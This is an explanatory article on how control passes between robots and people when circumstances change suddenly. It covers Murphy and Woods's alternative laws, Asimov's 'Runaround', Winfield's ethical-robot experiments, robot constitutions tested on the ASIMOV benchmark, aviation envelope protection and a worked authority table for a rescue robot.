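# Transferring control between robots and people when roles or circumstances change suddenly

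## What it means for control to change hands

In robotics, a transfer of control is a change in who controls all or part of what a robot does. For example, a pilot takes over from an autopilot, or an operator lets a search robot navigate a corridor by itself and takes back control at the stairs. Most transfers are routine. The difficult ones come at short notice, because a part has failed, the surroundings are unfamiliar, or someone the designers considered a bystander suddenly needs to move the robot. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, cite earlier work that links badly coordinated takeovers to real incidents, including autopilot disengagements in aviation and autonomous vehicle crashes.

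### Control, authority and role

Control means determining what the robot does next. This includes steering the robot directly and choosing a goal that the robot then reaches by its own route. A transfer can therefore be partial. For example, an operator may take over a robot's arm while the robot continues to control its tracks.

Authority is the right to take, keep or refuse control in a given role and situation. A role is a person's working relation to the robot (operator, supervisor, passenger, rescuer, bystander), and authority belongs to the role rather than the individual. The information a person needs also depends on the role. In *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions*, Scholtz (2003) proposed that designers work out what information the human and the robot need at each level of interaction. A supervisor who only picks destinations does not need the close view of the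 ground that an operator with a joystick depends on.

Authority and control come apart easily. An airline captain may take the aircraft from the co-pilot at any moment, but until the captain does so the co-pilot is flying it. The model that Banik and Hovakimyan propose makes this separation exact. One variable records who has control at each time step, the person or the robot, never both. A separate set of rules settles what happens when either of them tries to change it:

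- While the person has control, a bid by the robot alone changes nothing. Control passes to the robot only if both agree.
- While the robot has control, the person may take over without the robot's agreement, but the model gives this only a probability *p*. An alert operator has a high *p*; a tired or very trusting one has a low *p*.

The probability *p* affects whether a takeover is worth attempting. Suppose that human control would reduce future costs by Δ, and that the attempt costs *h* in attention and risk. If the robot is not itself offering to hand over, the attempt is worthwhile when *p*Δ is greater than *h*, or equivalently when Δ is greater than *h*/*p*. For an illustrative *h* of 2, Δ has to exceed 2.5 when *p* is 0.8 and 5 when *p* is 0.4. An operator with the same authority in both cases would rationally use it much later in the second. Banik and Hovakimyan tried the method on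 holding a quadrotor at a set altitude, and left determining *p* for real operators to future work. The model also has no separate term for a person taking control before they are ready, which is much of the practical difficulty, so any resulting trouble has to be included in *h*.

Some systems blend the person's commands with the robot's, so both affect the same motion at once. Engineers call this shared control. In these systems, transferring control means changing how much each one's commands affect the motion.

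### Two things that look similar

Roboticists also use the word "handover" for passing an object. *Object Handovers* (Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a joint action in which a giver transfers an object to a receiver. The physical exchange starts when the receiver first touches the object and ends when the giver has fully let go. A robot that passes a tool to a mechanic gives up the tool but keeps control of its own arm.

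Handing over control is like handing over an object in that the giver has to judge whether the receiver is ready, and the two have to agree on the moment. But a person can feel whether they are holding a wrench, and they have no such evidence of whether they control a robot. A driver may believe that the car is steering when its software has already disengaged, leaving nobody in control.

ISO (2006) defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action triggers to avert or reduce a hazard to people, machinery or work in progress. According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the standard, the stop must be available at all times and override the machine's other functions. It must also stay in force until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. Anyone can press the button, including a passer-by who doesn't know how the machine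 works, because they don't have to do anything else. The stop takes control away from the machine's software without giving it to anybody else. That is usually enough for a saw or a press, but if a robot stops in the only doorway of a burning building, someone still has to decide where it goes next.

### The third law of Murphy and Woods

In 2009 Robin Murphy, a specialist in rescue robots at Texas A&M University, and David Woods, who studies automation safety at Ohio State University, made transfer of control a design requirement. They wrote three laws as an alternative to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the third of which tells a robot to protect itself unless this conflicts with his first two. Murphy and Woods's first law says that people may deploy a robot only if the whole human-robot system meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Their second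 says that a robot must respond to people as their roles require. Their third, as printed in Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), says that a robot must have "sufficient situated autonomy to protect its own existence", as long as this protection "provides smooth transfer of control" and does not conflict with the other two laws. In the journal version, control passes "to other agents", a phrase the university's text omits. The phrase matters a little because the receiver may be another machine, or a different person from the one who had control before.

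Situated autonomy is the ability to act alone that a robot needs in its particular situation, not a general measure of its intelligence. A robot on a workbench next to its operator needs very little of it. If the same robot is operated over a radio link with a two-second delay, it must be able to brake at a hole by itself, because its sensors detect the edge before the operator sees it. Murphy and Woods accept that this autonomy sometimes limits the person's control. For example, where reaction times are very short, a pilot may be unable to override certain automatic commands that keep the aircraft within its safe limits.

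The law departs from Asimov mainly by attaching a condition to self-protection. A robot that protects itself by preventing anyone from taking control breaks the law. Woods's example, in the Ohio State University text, is a robot at a ledge. It should stay away from the edge by default, but if a human needs it to drive off, control has to pass smoothly to a person with the authority to override that default.

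As Murphy and Woods explain the wording, the system moves from its current division of roles to a new one that suits the "disruption, impasse, or opportunity". A disruption is something going wrong, such as a jammed track. At an impasse, the robot cannot get any further even though nothing has broken. An opportunity can arise without any trouble, as when a person on the spot knows a better way round. Murphy and Woods include changes that someone anticipates, so a transfer may come before the difficulty. They also allow control to pass in either direction between the person and the robot.

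The third law does not specify how much autonomy is sufficient or how to measure smoothness. Its form also should not be given too much weight, because Murphy chose it as a literary device. In *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a post on the website of CRASAR, a rescue-robotics centre, she recalls drafting the laws on a Saturday morning and insisting on three that mirrored Asimov's. She agreed with Woods that anyone who really wanted laws would do better to start over. The third law is best read as a statement of what designers should aim for, with the criteria taken from other sources.

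### Smooth and bumpy transfers

The term "bumpy" comes from aviation. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) drew on their own studies of airline pilots, on surveys and on incident reports to describe automation that compensates for a growing disturbance, unnoticed by the crew, until it nears the limit of what it can correct. The crew then takes over too late or unprepared, and the result is "a bumpy transfer of control and significant control excursions", where an excursion is a departure of the aircraft from its intended state. In their example, icing or engine trouble causes uneven lift. The autopilot holds the wings level with more and more correction, and a pilot who takes over when it is near its limit has an aircraft that is about to roll.

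Woods and Sarter report that this pattern has contributed to several incidents and accidents, but don't say how many. They list a late or bumpy transfer as one of several contributors that tend to occur together, along with fatigue, weak crew coordination, unusual flight conditions and small errors that add up. The mechanism is well described, but how much it contributed to any given accident is much harder to determine.

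A transfer is smooth when the receiver is ready, the robot's behaviour stays within safe limits and everyone involved knows who is in control. It is bumpy when it comes too late or the receiver is unprepared, so the system swings out of its intended state. To check whether a transfer is smooth, an observer could ask the receiver just before the switch what the robot is doing and what lies ahead of it. From the takeover request (the robot's signal that a person should take control) until the robot has settled again, the observer would compare its speed, tilt and distance from obstacles with limits the team set beforehand. Afterwards, the observer would ask each person separately who has control, and the answers should match.

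Some transfers are neither smooth nor bumpy. For example, an operator who doesn't understand the situation may grab the joystick and keep the robot on its path by luck. Anyone who judges the transfer only by the robot's path will count it as a success, but the same operator may drive the robot down a stairwell the next time.

### Four triggers

Four kinds of change call for a transfer, and they leave different parties able to receive control.

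Control may have to change hands because the robot fails, as when a delivery robot's distance sensor stops working and a remote operator has to steer by camera. It may also have to change hands because of the person. If a driver falls asleep, for example, the car has to stop itself. Or the surroundings may change while both the person and the machine are working properly, as when ice builds up on a wing until the autopilot can no longer compensate.

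The remaining trigger is a change in the relationship between the people and the robot, such as when a person in the street becomes a car's driver. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how one of Waymo's driverless cars stopped sideways across a road during a U-turn in the confusion after a shooting, while an ambulance behind it tried to get past. A police officer scanned a QR code on the car to reach the company's specialists, and about 30 seconds later he could get into the front seat. He then needed nearly a minute, in contact with Waymo, to disengage the automation and drive the car into a parking garage. The company says the whole episode lasted under three minutes.

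The company had prepared for this change of role. Waymo (2024) had listed secure protocols for emergency manual disengagement among the features it developed with help from emergency officials. Even so, the transfer only partly met the definition of a smooth one. The car made no dangerous movement during the takeover, and the officer followed a procedure that Waymo teaches to emergency responders. But bystanders were shouting at an empty car to go, which suggests that they did not know who, if anyone, was in charge of it. The ambulance also had to wait, which shows that a robot can be a hazard even when it is stationary.

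The triggers can be hard for a robot to tell apart. It stops receiving radio commands whether the operator has collapsed, its receiver has broken, or a concrete wall is blocking the signal.

### A robot in a damaged plant

Murphy writes in the CRASAR post that rescue robotics has "humans behind the robot and humans in front of the robot". The following invented example, used from here on, includes both. A tracked robot is moving through a damaged industrial plant at 0.5 metres a second to inspect it. Its operator sits outside and controls it over an unreliable radio link. If the link drops for four seconds, the robot travels two metres before another command can arrive. Inside the plant, a firefighter comes across the robot. She has never operated it, but she can see the floor it stands on, which the operator can see only when the link is working.

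Before the robot goes in, the people responsible decide who may take control of it, and whether that includes a firefighter who meets it by chance. Once it is inside, someone or something has to notice when a transfer is needed, for example when the link fails with the robot six metres from a hole in the floor. The robot's software then chooses whom to ask and sends a takeover request. The time budget is the time between the request and the moment when it is too late to act. At 0.5 metres a second, that is at most 12 seconds, minus the time the robot needs to brake. Meanwhile, the robot slows down to keep itself safe and, if nobody answers, stops short of the edge in its fallback state, the lowest-risk condition it can reach by itself. If the firefighter answers, she needs to know what the robot was doing and why it sent the request before she steers it. The software then stops driving and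 she starts, and once the link is back, the operator's screen shows that she has control. When she has finished, control returns to the operator or the robot, which is another transfer that the receiver has to be ready for. The team tests the whole sequence, preferably in rehearsals before anyone has to rely on it in a real plant.

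## Why fixed rules such as Asimov's do not settle who should be in control

In *Runaround*, Asimov (1942) gave fictional robots three laws in a fixed order of priority. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey people unless that would break the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that would conflict with either of the others.

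*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) states that nobody had seriously proposed building real robots to follow Asimov's laws. But *Science Fiction's Robotics Laws Need Reality Check* (Hsu, Space.com) reports that South Korea used the laws as a guide for its Robot Ethics Charter. Whether or not anyone takes them seriously as engineering, the laws are worth testing because they are the simplest version of a tempting idea, that if the rules have a clear enough order, nobody has to settle separately who should be in control when something goes wrong.

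### The stalemate in "Runaround"

Two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the photocells that shield their station from the sun. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool 17 miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not returned, and its radio signal shows that it circled the pool four times in two hours. Powell works out that the Second and Third Laws cancel out at a certain distance from the pool. A gas near the pool corrodes iron, so the Third Law pushes Speedy away, and the manufacturer made that push unusually strong because the model is expensive. Donovan gave his order casually, so the Second Law pulls Speedy towards the pool only weakly.

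Taken literally, the laws would send Speedy straight into the gas, because the Second outranks the Third. In the story he circles instead, because each law acts as a force whose strength depends on the danger or on how firmly someone gave the order.

A small model with invented numbers shows why the robot stays at roughly the same distance from the pool. Suppose the order pulls it inward with a constant strength of 2, and the danger pushes it outward with a strength of 50/*r*, where *r* is the distance from the pool in metres. The two are equal when 50/*r* = 2, so *r* = 25. At 20 metres the push is 2.5 and the robot retreats. At 30 metres the push is about 1.7 and the robot advances. The robot therefore returns to 25 metres after a small disturbance, but it is free to circle the pool because neither force acts along the circle.

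A firmer order moves the circle but doesn't end the stalemate. As Powell says, "we can only change the position of balance". If Donovan doubles the pull to 4, the balance shifts to 12.5 metres, which is still short of the pool. Doubling the push instead shifts it out to 50 metres. The engineers increase the push in a similar way by smashing jars of oxalic acid behind Speedy, because the acid gives off more of the gas in the heat. Speedy comes towards them, then drifts back as the gas clears.

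An extremely strong order would get the robot to the pool. If the selenium begins 2 metres from the source of the gas, where the push is 25, any pull above 25 is enough. But the robot would then be standing in the gas, just as it would under the strict ranking, and might seize up before it could bring anything back. With a weaker pull, it would never reach the selenium. Neither setting lets someone with a better idea decide what the robot should do.

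Speedy would have done better to go back to within radio range, about two miles, and report the gas. The engineers knew of three selenium pools, so Donovan could have sent it to another one. He does this at the end of the story, and the robot is back in 42 minutes. The laws do not forbid such a report. Donovan could even have ordered Speedy to return if it got stuck, and the Second Law would have covered that order. But the laws do not require a report, define being stuck or name anyone to receive control. By the time the engineers find Speedy, they can no longer take control by giving an order. When Powell orders it to come, it recites Gilbert and Sullivan and runs off.

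Powell ends the stalemate by walking into the sunlight, where he will die unless Speedy carries him out, so that the First Law overrides the other two. The engineers had already been in mortal danger for hours, but the First Law had no effect because Donovan's order had not mentioned the danger, and a robot can act only on the information it has.

During the rescue, an older robot also detects Powell's danger and starts towards him. Powell orders it to stop because he needs Speedy to come instead. It keeps coming, since the First Law outranks his order. Powell understands the situation better than either robot, but the ranking of the laws gives his judgement no weight.

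Asimov wrote such failures into his stories on purpose. In The Conversation's *Beyond Asimov*, Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, points out that in several of the early stories the laws act like forces that balance at unintended points, and people then have to find a way out. Stories are not evidence about real robots, but an experiment provides some.

### Two people in danger at once

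Winfield and colleagues built a small wheeled robot, A, that could predict the results of its own actions. Every half second, its software simulated about 30 possible moves, each for ten seconds ahead, using a simulator that ran about 600 times faster than real time. It then estimated how dangerous each move would be for the robot and for anyone nearby. If the person was equally safe whatever A did, A took an action that was safe for itself. Otherwise, it took the action with the least bad outcome for the person.

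In the researchers' worked example, a person is walking towards a hole, and danger is scored from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If the robot stands still, it scores 0 and the person scores 10. If it moves into the person's path, they collide at low speed and both score 4, so the rule selects the collision.

The researchers marked out a virtual hole 60 centimetres square in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. Other small robots stood in for people. They could not detect the hole, but they turned aside when robot A came close, so A could save them by getting in their way. A avoided the hole every time when it was alone, and it rescued the "human" in every run when only one was heading for the hole.

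The researchers then sent two "humans" towards the hole from equal distances, and ran this trial 33 times. A rescued at least one of them in 19 runs (about 58 per cent), including 3 (9 per cent) in which it rescued both. It rescued neither in the other 14. The blog post *on internal models part 2 ethical robot* (Winfield, 2014) describes one of the failures as showing "really great dithering". The successes were partly due to luck. The robots never started from exactly the same place at exactly the same moment, so A's software sometimes registered one danger slightly before the other, and A went to that one.

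*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), a follow-up, describes how the system gave each action a weighted sum of scores for progress towards the goal, danger to the robot, danger to the "humans" and closeness to them, then took the action with the highest total. Two equal dangers pulled the robot in two directions, much as two laws pull Speedy in "Runaround". Speedy's conflict is between different laws, so a stricter ranking would at least end his circling. In the experiment the same rule applied to both "humans", so reordering the rules could not have given either one priority.

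Robot A saved a lone "human" in every run, so even an arbitrary tie-break such as "go to the one on the left" would probably have let it save one of the two nearly every time. Winfield and colleagues considered adding such a rule but left it out because they thought the choice should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. The experiment shows that somebody has to make certain choices before the robot sets off, and that these choices are not built into the software by default. It does not show that rule-following robots must dither.

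Asking a person during the run would not have helped. In the illustrated run, A had detected both dangers by 5.7 seconds, and by 10.5 seconds it had missed its chance. Nobody could take in the scene and give a considered answer in under five seconds. When time is that short, a fixed rule is the best option, provided people have agreed on it beforehand.

The set-up was much easier than a real rescue. A tracking system gave A the position of everything, a laptop ran its simulations, and the researchers had programmed A's model of the arena in advance, so it could not have responded to a change in the surroundings. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) describes a later version in which the robot waves its arms to point out the right button when the "human" heads for the wrong one. Such a warning can work without the robot getting in anyone's way.

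### What Murphy and Woods objected to

Murphy and Woods's case against Asimov's laws concerns the assumptions behind them more than the order they come in.

Murphy and Woods think the biggest problem is that the First Law makes the robot responsible for safety in all its dealings with people. Legally, a robot is a product, and liability falls on its owner or manufacturer. After an accident, people look for whoever set the robot up wrongly or failed to stop it. The robots in Asimov's stories have what Murphy and Woods call functional morality, meaning they understand enough to make moral decisions themselves. Murphy and Woods contrast this with operational morality, which connects what a robot does to the decisions of the people who design, buy and run it. Murphy put this more bluntly to Hsu, saying "if you make something it's your problem."

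If a robot were solely responsible for safety, it would not need a person standing by to take control. Murphy and Woods's first alternative to Asimov's laws instead places that responsibility on the people who deploy the robot. In practice, they say, the team should have a written safety plan and checklists for things that might go wrong, and the robot should carry a recorder like an aircraft's and respond sensibly when it loses its radio link or satellite positioning. They also suggest that developers imagine what a group of experts would write about their robot after an accident. As an example of what to avoid, they cite a Carnegie Mellon team that set out in 1995 to drive an autonomous car from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles without all the necessary permissions and had to stop in Kansas.

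The Second Law has a different fault. It requires a robot to obey any human being. Suppose that in the damaged plant, the firefighter tells the robot to come to her while the operator tells it to stay put. Neither order harms anyone, so the First Law does not apply, and the Second Law covers both orders equally. If the software resolves this by obeying the latest order, control switches back and forth with every message, and neither person can tell who has it.

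Under Murphy and Woods's alternative, the robot responds to people as their roles require. It might ignore a hacker completely. If someone gives an order beyond their authority, it might ask them to have a superior confirm it. People may also speak to a robot without giving an order, as when a bystander reports a fire.

Both laws also assume that robots can perceive people and understand language. Murphy and Woods objected in 2009 that robots could not reliably recognise people, let alone work out what they intended. Many detected people indirectly, through heat or movement, which worked only in limited settings. Computers could turn speech into words fairly consistently but could not hold an open-ended conversation.

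Finally, the laws do not account for unexpected events. Murphy and Woods say that nobody can predict a particular disturbance in detail, but that disturbances are practically certain to occur, so designers have to prepare for them. In Hsu's article, Murphy criticises researchers who assume that they can give a robot a complete model of its world. She had watched operators quickly get into difficulty at Disaster City, Texas A&M's training site for rescuers, and said that transfer of control was the problem "over and over again". Woods considered NASA's approach better, because its controllers let a spacecraft do more by itself while conditions are safe and restrict it when something unusual happens.

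### What newer systems have changed

The objection about perception and language was about technology that has since changed a great deal. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall that roboticists in 2009 dismissed Asimov's laws partly because nobody knew how to program rules written in English. A language model can now take rules in plain English as part of its instructions. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, call such a set of rules a constitution.

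Researchers tested 339 constitutions on the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of scenes and instructions, some based on hospital injury reports. The model had to decide whether an instruction was undesirable, such as telling a robot chef to leave a lit stove unattended, and they compared its answers with people's. Guessing would score about 50 per cent. They also ran an adversarial version in which they told the model to treat good as bad but still follow its constitution, to see how much guidance the written rules provided by themselves.

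| Rules given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Best generated constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Asimov's laws did respectably here, but the normal scores vary little, and even "Do no harm" reached 86.3 per cent. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect the model more than the rules. The comparison with no rules is also uneven, because the model had to answer a vaguer question when it had no constitution. The best constitution had 128 rules and about 300,000 characters, too long for most people to check.

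Some of the generated rules contain the step that Speedy lacked. One has the robot seek help from human supervisors in unfamiliar situations, and another has it report problems to the appropriate personnel. These rules are improvements, but they leave open who the supervisor is, how long the robot should wait for an answer and what it should do in the meantime. The benchmark does not measure any of this either, so a model could classify every instruction correctly and still hand over control badly.

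The researchers also had a second model check commands for a self-driving robot, in a scenario where an attacker had corrupted the first model. In a test of only seven situations, the checker caught all seven dangerous commands with some constitutions and five with a four-law version of Asimov's. The test measured only whether the checker caught dangerous commands, so it doesn't show who should drive after one is blocked.

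Sermanet and colleagues mention handover of control to humans as an advantage of constitutions, by which they mean that people can read and edit the rules. This gives people control over how the robot will behave in general, but it does not help a firefighter who needs to move the robot immediately. The researchers also found that a rule may suit one place and not another. One generated rule had the robot avoid door handles unless an adult was supervising, which might be sensible in a hospital but would severely limit the robot almost anywhere else.

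*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark, and its results suggest that perception lags behind language. Leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury 92.3 per cent of the time on average when they read a description of a scene. They did worse with video, with a gap of 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 per cent for GPT-5.

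One of the video questions, which is closely related to transferring control, requires the model to find the last moment when someone could still have prevented the injury. A time budget ends at that moment. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average. The robot in the plant travels about 38 centimetres in that time, which is tolerable six metres from a hole but dangerous at its edge.

Jindal and colleagues also gave models written limits for a particular robot body, such as a maximum load of 20 kilograms, and asked them to point to objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. The models broke the limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. Extra training on such limits improved the results, and later models may well do better. But a model may still misinterpret a limit in its instructions, whereas a limit in the motor controller holds whatever the model outputs, as long as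 the controller works.

According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, the release of Gemini Robotics 2 on July 30, 2026 included a new evaluation called ASIMOV-Agentic. *ARC* calls this evaluation necessary but insufficient, because it tests how a model behaves but does not settle what a specific robot is authorised to do at a specific site. The proposal offers its own framework to fill that gap, which could bias its assessment, but the distinction is sound. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, describes a limitation of such tests. A real robot acts continuously, and a single action can immediately change the risk, so resetting a simulation after a failure does not show that a physical robot could have recovered.

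So the objection about language mostly no longer applies, and the one about perception is weakening. The objections about responsibility and roles do not depend on technology in the same way. A robot might recognise a firefighter from her uniform and still not know whether the plant's owner allows firefighters to drive it. Better perception will not help if the owner has never decided. The objection about surprise depends partly on technology. A more capable system will cope with many events that would have defeated a robot in 2009, so it will need rescuing less often. But Sermanet and colleagues say that no constitution can be perfect, because nobody can fully predict the future.

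### Objections to the alternative laws

Murphy and Woods's laws are also rules, and they are vaguer than Asimov's. The second law depends on the word "appropriate", and the third, which ties a robot's self-protection to transfer of control, depends on "smooth". Two companies could build robots that respond to a firefighter in opposite ways and both claim to comply. The first law relies on existing legal and professional standards, so it is only as good as those standards.

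The objection is correct but less damaging than it seems. Asimov's laws are meant to produce the robot's decision directly, so a gap in them is a gap in its behaviour. Murphy and Woods's laws are mainly a guide to what designers have to specify. A designer who reads that a robot should respond appropriately to roles still has to list the roles and responses. The law is useful if it prompts that work, but not if a company quotes it in its marketing and never writes the list.

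IEEE Computer Society's *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016) summarises in one sentence a reply that both Asimov's laws and the alternative laws assume a robot can make moral decisions, when those decisions depend on how the human and the machine work together. This objection seems unfair to the first alternative law, which is addressed to people, but it is stronger against the second. If the robot has to work out what is appropriate while it is operating, it is making part of the moral judgement itself. Designers can reduce that part, but not eliminate it, by settling the common cases in advance.

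The strongest objection is that fixed rules often work. Jindal and colleagues drew on industrial standards for their benchmark, including ISO/TS 15066, which gives guidance on limiting the power and force of robots that work alongside people. A limit on how hard a robot's arm may press can be applied without a theory of roles, because it is the same whether the arm touches a technician or a visitor.

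In The Conversation, Kuipers also defends simple rules for emergencies that leave no time to deliberate, such as a child running into traffic. He requires that the robot be able to learn from feedback afterwards, because its quick response may turn out to have been wrong. He still concludes that no simple fixed set of rules is adequate by itself.

### Which jobs fixed rules can do

A fixed rule works well when the robot can measure the rule's trigger and the right response does not depend on who is present or what they know. Several jobs in the damaged plant meet both conditions, but others don't.

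| Job | Is a fixed rule enough? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Staying below a speed or force limit | Yes | The robot can measure both, and the limit is the same for everyone |
| Stopping when someone presses the emergency stop | Yes | The person needs no particular role or knowledge |
| Choosing between two people in danger with five seconds left | Yes, if people agreed on the rule beforehand | There is no time to ask |
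| Asking for help when the robot makes no progress | Partly | A timer can trigger the request, but does not show who can help |
| Choosing between the operator's order and the firefighter's | Only in cases that someone foresaw | The answer depends on their roles, the radio link and who can see the floor |
| Judging whether the firefighter is ready to steer | No | It depends on what she has understood at that moment |
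| Handling an event that nobody anticipated | Only as far as stopping or holding still | Someone still has to decide what happens next |

The emergency stop leaves open who gets control afterwards. Ranking people instead of laws, with the operator first and the firefighter second, would settle this only while the radio link works. If the link drops with the robot six metres from the hole, the operator can't be reached, and the firefighter, who can see the floor, has to wait. The team could add a condition that control passes to the firefighter when the link is down. But suppose the link then returns with a picture three seconds old. At 0.5 metres a second, the robot has moved 1.5 metres since that picture, and control returns to the operator under the ranking while the firefighter is still steering round the hole.

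If the order were reversed and the firefighter came first, she could drive the robot away from a valve the operator had sent it to watch, without ever learning that the valve was leaking.

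## Deciding in advance who may take control

Ranking the operator and the firefighter fails because it gives one of them priority over everything the robot does. The firefighter may only need the robot out of her way for half a minute. If someone has divided up the robot's functions beforehand and decided when her authority ends, she can move the robot without also taking over valve monitoring.

The team can record these decisions in an authority table, with one row for each class of situation. The columns show who may start a transfer, who may refuse it, which functions pass to the new controller and when that authority expires. Banik and Hovakimyan's rules for one person and one robot would fit in a single row. The plant needs more rows because two people there might take control.

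A table also makes gaps easier to find. Control of three of the plant robot's functions can be transferred separately: driving the tracks, moving the arm and choosing the task. With seven situations, the team should be able to name exactly one controller for each of 21 combinations. Two controllers may send the tracks conflicting commands, and a robot with no controller must be able to hold still safely.

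### Who is able to take over what

Before deciding who may take over a function, the team needs to know who is able to. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes a method for working this out, called interdependence analysis. Coactive design treats a robot and the people around it as partners who depend on each other, rather than trying to make the robot as independent as possible.

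The designers first break the work into steps and list what each step requires, such as seeing, knowing or moving something. They then choose one party to perform a step and grade its ability on a four-colour scale. The colours show whether the performer can do the step reliably alone, can do it alone but less reliably, can do it only with help, or cannot do it. The designers also grade every other party as a possible helper, according to whether its help would make the step faster, would make it more reliable, is essential, or is impossible. They then repeat the grading with a different performer.

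A simplified version for the plant, with invented grades, might look like this.

| Step | Robot | Operator outside | Firefighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the edge of the hole | Alone, less reliably in dust | Only with the robot's camera and the link | Alone |
| Judging whether the floor will hold | Cannot | Only with help from someone inside | Alone, but not always reliably |
| Driving the tracks | Alone | Only with the link | Only if the controls explain themselves |
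| Knowing why the robot is there | Only what someone has told it | Alone | Only if the robot or the operator tells her |

When the link fails, the operator can no longer help with any step. The firefighter and the robot can cover the first three steps between them, but the firefighter doesn't know about the valve. The robot therefore needs a panel that shows its current task. She could steer from that panel, or point out a route for the robot to drive by itself. Pointing out a route requires less skill from her but more capable software.

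Johnson and colleagues want each party to be able to see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and influence it. They used the method for their entry in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 contest with simulated disaster robots, and their team came first out of 26. We can't tell from the win how much was due to the method and how much to the team's skill. The analysis also covers only ability, and a visitor who is good with joysticks may be able to drive the robot without having permission to do so.

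### When the robot may refuse a person

Aircraft designers have not always given the pilot final authority in every situation. In normal operation, the flight computers of an Airbus A320 stop the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees, however far the pilot moves the stick, and limit how sharply the pilot can pull up. Engineers call this envelope protection because it keeps the aircraft within the range of speeds, angles and loads that it can safely fly. The pilot still decides where the aircraft goes. The computers can override the pilot only at these limits, where a startled pilot could stall the aircraft before noticing the mistake.

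Boeing chose a softer limit for its 777. The controls become harder to move as the aircraft approaches the edge of its flight envelope, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go past it.

A hard limit depends on the sensor data it uses. In October 2008, one of the data units on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false readings of the angle at which the wings met the air. The flight computers twice pushed the nose down, and the captain's first pull on the stick seemed to have no effect. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that more than 100 people were injured. Airbus computers normally turn off some of their protections when sensors disagree too much, but on this flight the software accepted some of the false readings.

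A robot's right to refuse should therefore cover only things that it measures faster or better than the person does, and should lapse when its sensor readings become doubtful. In the plant, the robot should refuse to cross the edge of the hole if the operator is steering from a picture that is three seconds old. But if the firefighter is standing beside it and can see that the "hole" is a dark puddle, she should be able to override the refusal by holding down a second button.

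### An authority table for the plant

The speeds and times in this table are invented. A real team would set them by testing the robot.

| Situation | Who may start a transfer | Who may refuse | What passes | When the authority lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link working, no trouble | Operator or robot | Operator; the robot only at a hazard | Tracks, arm or task | When the operator takes it back |
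| Link down for 5 seconds | Robot | Nobody | Tracks, to the robot, to slow down and stop | When the link has worked for 10 seconds and the operator accepts control |
| Link down, robot stopped, firefighter needs it moved | Firefighter, from the panel | Robot, at a hazard, unless she overrides it | Tracks only, at up to 0.3 metres a second | When she presses "finished" or leaves the panel for 10 seconds |
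| Link working, firefighter needs it moved | Firefighter, from the panel | Operator, within 5 seconds; robot as above | Tracks only, at the same speed | As above |
| Operator collapses | Second operator, with a separate login | Nobody | Everything the first operator controlled | When the site commander names a replacement |
| Unknown person gives an order | Nobody | Robot | Nothing | Does not apply |
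| Anything else | Site commander | Robot, at a hazard | Whatever the commander names; until then the robot holds still | At a time the commander sets |

Any function that isn't transferred stays with whoever had it. If that person can't be reached, the robot holds the arm still and keeps its last task. Anyone may press the emergency stop, whichever row applies. The team also has to decide who may reset it. Otherwise, a frightened visitor who presses it could leave the robot stuck in a corridor while the link is down.

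At first the firefighter is a bystander. She may stop the robot or report what she sees, but she may not drive it. When the link fails, the robot stops four metres short of the hole, in the passage through which she has to carry a casualty. The operator loses control of the tracks five seconds after the failure, and once the robot has stopped, the panel offers that control to her. She becomes the driver when she accepts. She has the same training as before, but her role has changed because nobody else can move the robot and it is in her way.

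If the link returns while she is steering, she keeps control of the tracks until she has finished. If the link was working all along, the operator has five seconds to tell her that the valve is leaking. This wait is a compromise, because a longer one would delay the casualty, but an operator who is distracted for six seconds loses the chance to object.

The second operator needs a separate login because someone who sits down at a collapsed colleague's screen gets all of that colleague's permissions, including any the newcomer isn't trained to use. The log would also show the wrong person in control.

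The last row is the default, for situations the team did not foresee. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the company's cars keep encountering situations they have no script for. The team can't write instructions for such situations in advance, but it can use the default row to list whom to ask.

### What remote staff may do to a robotaxi

Companies that run driverless vehicles have already had to decide who may take control. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven of them what their remote staff are allowed to do. Most described remote assistance, in which a distant person answers queries from the vehicle or suggests a route while the vehicle keeps driving itself. This differs from remote driving, in which the person steers.

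Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, does not allow remote driving. Interiano writes in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (2026) that the company's specialists can only offer information or advice, and that a truck acts on this only if it can find a safe way to do so. May Mobility's vehicles can request approval to go beyond their pre-approved behaviour. The company told Markey in a letter that the vehicle must still validate anything staff suggest or approve, so either the staff or the vehicle can block the manoeuvre.

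Waymo gave a similar account in its letter of February 17, 2026. Its staff give advice when a car sends a request, and the car's software can reject that advice. Each agent's account opens only the tools that the agent has been trained and certified to use, and staff have no access to the system that enforces this limit. A senior team in the United States handles collisions and talks to the police.

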